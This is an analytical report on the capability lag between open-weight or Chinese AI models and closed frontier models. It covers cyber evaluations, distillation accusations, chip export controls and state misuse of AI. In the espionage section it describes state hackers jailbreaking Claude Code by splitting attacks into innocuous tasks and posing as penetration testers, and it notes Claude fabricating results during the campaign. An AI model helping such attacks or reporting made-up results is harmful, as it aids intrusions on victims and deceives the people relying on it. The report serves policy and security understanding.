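AISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 in its own study in July 2026. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 narrow tasks, allowing five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest 18 tasks suit a technically trained beginner, and the hardest 8 normally require at least ten years of security experience. At every difficulty level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

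AISI also gave each model ten runs on its 32-step range, "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release.

Together, these results led AISI to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI has more confidence in the narrow-task results than in the cyber-range results because it has many more narrow tasks. It also can't tell from the range runs whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't stay on track through a long operation.

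The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs. Extra runs help a lot with a step that the model completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete.

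#### Kimi K3

The UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, while it was still available only through Moonshot's service. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests, which they reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches. The early ones include running the faulty code and making the program crash. Later ones include reading and writing the program's memory at will and controlling the order in which it runs instructions. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which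 means making the target run any program the attacker chooses.

Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's earlier report had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points between test runs means little. But K3's score came entirely from milestones short of full control. It achieved arbitrary code execution on 0 of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

K3 came closer on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which no open-weight model in AISI's study earlier that month had done. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

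With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt has an independent 10% chance, at least one of ten will succeed about 65% of the time. But the range had no defenders, and a real network might not allow that many attempts because its defenders could notice the first one.

#### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

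K3 soon lost the open-weight lead in hacking. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August and reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). That is more than double GLM-5.2's score and close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai and CAISI may have tested under different conditions.

Later tests support the claim of a large jump. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI's 17 September assessment rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Their own analysis, for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so on that comparison the lag was a little over four months. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in the subject,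 but the security company Irregular also recorded its best result yet for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Epoch estimates a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of the capabilities index and finds GLM-5.3 level with where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the estimate to 16 October. Six to seven months before that is March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Epoch counted this way, about two of those months passed after GLM-5.3 came out, and the estimate agrees well with Anthropic's comparison. If Epoch counted back from the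 model's launch in August, the two disagree.

In the newest measurement, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model finished the hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, four to five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July, while the models anyone can download have become much more capable.

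That result is more striking because Moonshot had cut back K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the cut targeted the model's ability to write working exploits. An attack on a whole network also takes planning, persistence and the use of ordinary tools, and a developer can't easily remove those without making the model worse at legitimate work.

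#### From months to ability

Lyptus Research's work offers one way to convert open-weight models' lag in months into a gap in capability. Lyptus used 291 tasks to estimate how long a hacking task models can handle, measured by the time it would take a human. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models lag by 5.7 months. Because the lag equals one doubling time, the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

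Lyptus also found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. With task length doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. This result is for a closed model and doesn't establish that open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens. If they do, a patient attacker could make up the whole lag by spending more on computing.

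Converting between months of lag and differences in capability works only while progress is steady. AISI's July study compared open-weight models with closed ones from before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI warned that it could not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat that jump. Kimi K3, for example, was about three months behind in July on Raschka's general measure, but during those months closed models had gained the ability to take full control of a browser engine, which K3 still lacked.

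### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
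| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Cyber | Open models up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 months |

Open-weight models aren't always further behind on hacking than in other areas. Epoch's figures are consistent with a larger gap on hacking, but CAISI found a smaller one for GLM-5.2.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8% on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, but solved only 40.0% of the hacking tasks in a test called Cybench, where GPT-5 solved 73.5%. GPT-5 led by 91.9% to 84.3% on a second set of contest problems, so the ranking can change even between two mathematics tests. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, Epoch AI found open-weight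 models about seven months behind.

An overall score can also hide the abilities that matter most for security. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index at release. But OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cyberattack, so a higher score on that index shouldn't be taken to mean that a model is better at hacking.

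**Contamination.** A model may have seen a public benchmark's questions, or many very similar ones, during training, in which case its score overstates how well it can solve new problems. Epoch believes that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train more for the public ones. It therefore believes that its own estimate of the lag is too short.

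CAISI's PortBench is a private test, so no developer can have trained on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Converted to the rating scale, the scores in CAISI's table put GPT-5.5 ahead of GLM-5.2 by about 58 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and about 278 on PortBench, as one would expect if GLM-5.2's training data had been contaminated with the public test. But Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by about 135 points on both. The two benchmarks test different skills, so contamination is probably only part of the explanation.

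**Weak elicitation**, or failing to get a model to do its best, makes the lag look longer than it is. A model needs suitable prompts, tools and settings, and evaluators often know less about a new Chinese model than about an American one they have tested for years. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10%. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up. AISI made no special effort to tune the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

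Evaluators also switch off the outer safeguards of closed models for these tests, with the developers' help, to measure the models' full ability. This is right for comparing the models themselves, but a member of the public who wants help with hacking gets the closed model with its restrictions and the open one without any.

**Unreleased models.** Raschka and Epoch both warn that closed developers may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models. No public index includes the internal Claude model behind November's cryptography results, for example. The best downloadable model is therefore further behind the best model in existence than the published lags suggest. A Chinese developer could also be holding back a model without outsiders knowing.

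**Choice of dates.** Epoch's data list OpenAI's o3 as announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Measuring from the announcement instead of the release adds 117 days to the lag of any open-weight model that later matched o3. Comparing the dates when training ended would be ideal, but developers seldom publish them. With release dates, a closed developer that spends an extra month on safety testing appears to have a lead one month shorter, even though its rivals have not sped up.

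The true gap may be longer than the usual estimates because of contamination and unreleased models, or shorter because of poor elicitation. It seems reasonable for people planning defences to expect the abilities of today's publicly available closed models to be downloadable within about half a year, and quite possibly within three or four months. Whether that leaves enough time to prepare depends on the kind of threat.

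### The gap between countries

China's lag and the open-weight lag can differ, even though all of the open-weight models that have set the lags since the spring of 2026 are Chinese. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 24 October, 53 days after Fable 5.1 had reached the same score, and published the weights 11 days later. China's lag at launch was therefore 53 days, and the open-weight lag was 64.

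China's lag and the open-weight lag are close because the best Chinese models have usually been open-weight. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max as a closed model in September 2025, but it scores 144.9 on Epoch's index, slightly below the 145.8 of an open-weight Qwen model from two months earlier. If a Chinese developer kept a much stronger model closed, China's lag would shrink but the open-weight lag would not.

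The gap between open and closed models can exist within a single country, or even a single company. The American company OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, when it already knew how to build a better one, the closed model GPT-5, which it released two days later. Epoch scores gpt-oss at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0, a difference slightly larger than the average gap between open and closed models in 2026.

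Among open-weight models, the United States trails China. By Raschka's count, Ergo was almost three months further behind than K3.1 Pro on 3 December. This gap reflects American companies' decisions about which models to release openly more than their technical ability.

A policy can therefore change one gap without changing the other. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the open-weight lag would fall to zero that day, but Chinese developers would be as far behind as before, at least until they had used the weights to help train a new model.

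## How did developers abroad catch up so quickly?

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American companies because they have skilled researchers, build on published methods, train models efficiently, learn from the outputs of American models, and use American chips. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes. Separate shares would be hard to define because a good research team gets more out of the same chips and model outputs.

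### Talent and published research

Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, attributes much of Kimi K3's success to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). That is plausible, because designing a model of K3's size and keeping its training running across thousands of processors takes skill that developers can't get by questioning a chatbot.

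Much of the knowledge needed to build frontier models is public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017. OpenAI kept the training method for its first reasoning model secret in 2024, but within months DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a paper explaining how it had taught the model to reason. Moonshot then gave Kimi K2 much the same design as an earlier DeepSeek model. Chinese developers learn from each other as well as from Americans, and can skip experiments that others have already reported.

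Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that Chinese industry relies less on borrowing and reverse engineering every year. It notes that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that developers have built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. These figures show that people find Chinese models useful, but they don't show where the models' abilities came from.

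Publication can explain only part of China's progress, because developers in Europe and India can read the same papers and download the same weights but have not come as close to the frontier. China also has many experienced engineers, plenty of money and, despite American restrictions, a lot of computing power.

### Why a follower needs less computing power

Training methods improve and chips get cheaper, so matching last year's best model costs much less than building it did. A simple calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose again that more computing power and better methods together give every developer a ninefold gain each year. A developer with 1/c of the leader's computing power, using equally good methods, will reach the leader's present level after

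lag = ln(c) / ln(9) years

By Epoch AI's count, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers in early 2025 and China had 15%, a fivefold difference. The lag is nearly nine months with c = 5 and just under four with c = 2.

So a lag of several months is not in itself evidence of copying. The lag in general ability was about three months at the start of December, shorter than a fivefold disadvantage in computing power would predict. But the disadvantage in training may be smaller than fivefold, because American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. Epoch's count is also old and incomplete, and it assigned chips to countries by location, so chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia counted as Malaysian.

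Chinese developers could also be closer to the leaders because they have better methods. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that they build comparable models for a tenth of the cost. When Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, it said that a new design let the model, which has 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the company's claim is right, the design saves a lot of memory. How much computation it saves also depends on how many weights the model uses for each token.

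Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out in Froman's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Moonshot charges more for K3 than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagship models. Prices may not reflect costs, but these are hard to reconcile with a tenfold cost advantage.

Many of the best-known methods for saving computation are also available to everyone. K3's mixture-of-experts design saves much computation, but OpenAI's gpt-oss uses the same approach. A method that every developer uses leaves c unchanged. Efficiency gains have made Chinese models cheaper to train, but there is little public evidence that Chinese developers are much more efficient than American ones.

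### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer writes prompts that require a particular skill, such as repairing software, and sends thousands of variations to the teacher. The developer discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, and fine-tunes the student on the rest, which makes the student more likely to give similar answers.

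A company that owns the teacher model can give the student model more information by training it on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible token. An outsider usually sees only the tokens the teacher produced. Closed developers may also hide the teacher's reasoning, so the outsider gets only the final answer.

The teacher can also write tasks for the student to practise on, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student then learns from its own attempts and isn't limited to imitating the teacher.

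DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 shows how effective the basic method can be when a developer uses its own model as the teacher. DeepSeek trained two versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics contest. The one fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples produced with R1 solved 72.6%.

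Distillation works well for skills that appear in the teacher model's answers, such as reasoning, coding and using tools. It is a poor substitute for pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text. McGuire told Froman that copying lets Chinese companies skip a significant part, but not all, of the training process.

Distillation also can't directly transfer skills that the teacher model refuses to show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is one reason K3 scored well on general benchmarks in July but never took full control of a browser engine. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking.

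This is a reasonable guess, but Moonshot may have trained K3 less on hacking. Filters didn't hold Chinese developers back for long. In August, Z.ai reported a much higher score for GLM-5.3 on the same browser test. A developer can check automatically whether an attack works, so it can train a model in this skill through reinforcement learning, without examples from a teacher model.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

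On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these details:

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Why Anthropic named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Request data led to specific researchers |
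| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. DeepSeek sought Claude's hidden reasoning by asking it to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

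Anthropic's account is specific, and Anthropic says that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms in some cases. But the account describes the logs without reproducing them, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls. The account is good evidence of large-scale querying, but weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, because it doesn't measure how much any of those companies' models improved as a result.

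The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to who benefited. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of them, but the leading open-weight models of the following summer came from Z.ai and Moonshot. Anthropic did not accuse Z.ai in its February account.

If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, they came to about 17 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. That is far too little to replace pretraining but plenty for fine-tuning, since the exchanges outnumber DeepSeek's 800,000 examples by more than four to one.

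In July, after Moonshot launched K3, President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called such copying intellectual property theft and threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* notes that the administration objected only to large-scale, covert copying, and that Kratsios defended using distillation to make smaller, more efficient models.

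The public evidence for this charge is weaker than Anthropic's. McGuire told Froman that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its writing closely resembles Fable's. A model could pick up the name "Claude" from conversations people post online, so K3's use of the name is weak evidence by itself. The resemblance to Fable is stronger evidence, because text from a recent model has had less time to spread.

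Axios reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's. According to DW, the Chinese government rejected the accusations as baseless and called the American threats "technological bullying". Neaher doubts that distillation explains most of K3's progress, and compares distillation to teaching pupils to pass a test on a subject they don't fully understand.

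Newer evidence suggests that distillation has mattered to at least one leading Chinese developer. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release was delayed. An anonymous source told The Business Times that this was partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. If so, Z.ai was relying on the outputs of American models for something it could not quickly replace. The claim rests on that one source, but it is an unflattering admission for the company.

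Distillation probably saves Chinese developers months of work on the later stages of training. But it doesn't explain how they became able to train models with trillions of weights, which also required chips.

### How chip controls slow a developer down

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. With fewer chips, a developer must train smaller models or wait longer for each one, and can run fewer experiments beforehand. The controls also limit deployment, because serving customers uses computing power that could otherwise go to training.

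If Moonshot trained K3 on three times as much text as K2, as assumed earlier, the main training run took about 2.9 × 10^25 operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H200 might complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The run would take 12 weeks with 10,000 of these chips, or 11 months with 2,500. These estimates leave out failed runs, smaller experiments and most reinforcement learning.

Moonshot appears to depend heavily on foreign data centres. The company usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. If computing power determines the interval, at least half of Moonshot's supply is abroad. Under the earlier formula, halving a developer's computing power adds nearly four months to its lag.

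The controls therefore appear to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. The size of the delay is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what these companies would have built with unlimited chips. Graylin argues that the chip shortage also forced them to become more creative and efficient. If so, part of the delay was temporary.

### Buying, renting and smuggling American chips

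Chinese companies can legally buy some American chips, but still not the most advanced ones. Since 15 January 2026, US officials have considered licences for chips such as the H200 case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen for unauthorised remote users.

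Since November 2023, companies with Chinese parents have needed a licence even for chips they use in another country. The Commerce Department issued guidance restating this rule in May 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese companies had been getting advanced chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the need for a licence by renting chips instead of buying them. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Thailand could therefore rent a Chinese customer processors that an American company could not ship to Shanghai.

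McGuire told Froman that the White House said Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. The Decoder reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300, a chip covered by the controls. Even if this is true, whether Moonshot broke the law depends on who owned the chips and how they got to Thailand.

**Smuggling.** On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He had long denied that this was happening, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He still maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

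Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Huang testified that in 2024 he learned US officials were investigating whether the company had diverted chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Singapore has investigated whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia has opened its own investigation. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with China.

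Nobody has published a reliable count of the smuggled chips, but Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy 300,000 chips. Diverting 5% of them would supply 15,000, more than enough for the 12-week training run described above.

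But Megaspeed could also have helped Chinese developers without smuggling anything, by renting them remote access to chips that stayed in Malaysia. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, raises smuggling and remote access as separate problems. Better customs checks would help with smuggling but not with remote access.

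### What the remote access rule changed

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict renting as well. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance.

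That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for roughly 15,800 units, and the threshold equals about 760 of these chips. Data centres that work as one system count as a single centre, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large training job between linked buildings.

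With 760 H200s, the K3 training run in the earlier example would take about three years. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent a Chinese company without a licensed supply of chips from training a frontier model from scratch at one foreign site. It still allows a modest commercial service, since Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for running K3.

It would do little to stop the simplest kind of distillation. Fine-tuning K3 once on 17 billion tokens of copied answers would take those 760 chips about ten hours. Anthropic argues that chip controls limit distillation because copying at scale requires advanced chips. This argument holds for reinforcement learning with help from a teacher model, which can take a lot of computation, but not for training directly on the teacher's answers.

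The rule also covers chips a data centre already has if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Suppliers now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

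Enforcement will depend on what suppliers and data centres know about their customers, and a Chinese developer could hide behind a company registered elsewhere. Johnson notes that the rule requires suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns or controls a customer, but the Megaspeed case suggests such investigations can take years.

The rule may delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times. If the time between Moonshot's releases doubled to a year and each new model still arrived 64 days behind the frontier, as K3.1 Pro did, the company's average lag would rise from about five months to eight. That assumes a complete loss of overseas computing power, and another Chinese developer might release a better model in the meantime.

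### Copying and overtaking

A developer that relies on copying has to wait for a model to copy. MiniMax started querying Anthropic's new release in less than a day, but it would still have had to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. It also can't query a model that its developer keeps private. If American companies hold back their strongest models, copying becomes less useful, and the best Chinese models should fall further behind the best American ones.

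A student model can outperform its teacher on some tasks because it can learn from several teachers, train only on their best answers, and then improve through reinforcement learning. But this last step takes original work and computing power. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes distillation as economical but acknowledges that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

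In the summer of 2026, McGuire predicted to Froman that the American lead would grow within a year. Just Security is more doubtful, arguing that the controls can delay competitors but no longer determine who leads. The next major Chinese releases will help test these views. If they come late and well behind the frontier, that would suggest that rented chips and copied answers had mattered a lot. If they come on time, Chinese developers probably depend less on both than American officials believe, or have found ways round the restrictions.

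A Chinese developer with less computing power than the leader could still overtake it by inventing more efficient methods. If the developer's methods got e times as much out of each chip as the leader's, the earlier formula would become ln(c/e) / ln(9). With a fifth of the leader's computing power, the developer would be less than three months behind if its methods were three times as efficient, and ahead if they were more than five times as efficient. Copying the leader's methods can raise e only to 1, so a forecast that China will take the lead needs evidence of methods that American companies don't have, or of a large increase in China's computing power.

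## What dangers does another country's frontier AI pose?

A foreign state could use frontier AI for espionage, cyberattacks or war. People could come to depend on foreign models that are insecure, or that somebody abroad can switch off. A foreign developer could also lose control of a system and cause damage in other countries. The evidence is much better for espionage than for the other dangers, and many of the documented cases involve American models.

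### Espionage and cyberattack

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

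The hackers' software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Claude then looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, moved deeper into the network and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

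People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator worked for two to ten minutes. If every attack took four hours of Claude's time and ten minutes of a person's, one operator could run about 24 attacks at once.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes fabricated results, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check its account. The company may gain from showing how capable its model is, but it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed for a time.

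Other states have since done similar things. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian operation consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the design of a drone's vision system. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, and rewrote any detected malware until the products missed it. Defenders used to slow attackers down by publishing ways to recognise their tools, but this kind of automation makes that much less effective.

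No Russian developer has a model near the frontier, so a state evidently doesn't need its own frontier model to use frontier AI for spying. A domestic model offers privacy and a secure supply, because no foreign company can ban the hackers' accounts and warn their victims, as Anthropic did.

Chinese hackers use both American and Chinese models. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign against government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan in which the attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro together. Bloomberg reports, in Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. One would expect groups to carry out more attacks when AI does their routine work, but the timing doesn't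 prove that AI caused the increase.

Some groups have gone further to avoid being watched. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, reports that Chinese hackers run AI inside cloud systems they have already broken into, which also lets them use the victim's computing power. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

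#### The Artex breaches

In December 2026, US officials told The New York Times that hackers tied to China were most likely behind recent breaches of several government networks, including systems used by the CIA and the FBI. The hackers used Artex, a tool that directs AI agents through the steps of an attack. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer as a defensive tool, and others adapted it. The engineer removed the public code in October, but copies still circulate.

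Artex relies on outside models rather than its own, so the breaches are not evidence that a Chinese frontier model was needed. It typically tries known flaws that the victim has not patched. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, told Nextgov/FCW that attackers who move this fast give up stealth and depth. It was unclear how serious the breaches were. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

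The cases show that AI lets state hackers attack more targets with fewer people, but they don't yet show a state using its own frontier model to do something it could not have done with somebody else's. That may change as models get better at finding unknown software flaws, because a developer can keep its strongest model from foreigners while its own government uses it.

### Surveillance, weapons and military planning

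Surveillance used to need many people to read messages, translate them and decide whom to watch. Anthropic reports that an intelligence unit for religious affairs in China once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and picked 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A single consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks.

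In another case, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. The operator looked for people with money troubles or with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude refused several requests, including some for large numbers of fake personas.

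Most of this surveillance work is translation, sorting and ordinary programming, which models well behind the frontier can do. Delaying Chinese developers' next models would therefore do little to limit surveillance by the Chinese state.

Evidence about weapons is thinner, partly because armies seldom publish what they do. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists conventional weapons work among the misuse that Anthropic stopped. The best-known military case involves Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early version of Llama into ChatBIT, a model for answering military questions.

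Meta's licence prohibited military use. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, cites the ChatBIT case as a sign that licences offer little practical security once a model is public. But the researchers used only about 100,000 military dialogues, and nobody outside the project has shown that ChatBIT was useful or that the army adopted it.

In *Geopolitical Considerations* (2024), NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, listed many ways a foreign military could use American open weights, including target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms. The agency concluded that nobody knew how much open models added to what those militaries could do without them. Chinese companies now offer better open-weight models than Meta's Llama, so the Chinese military has little need for it.

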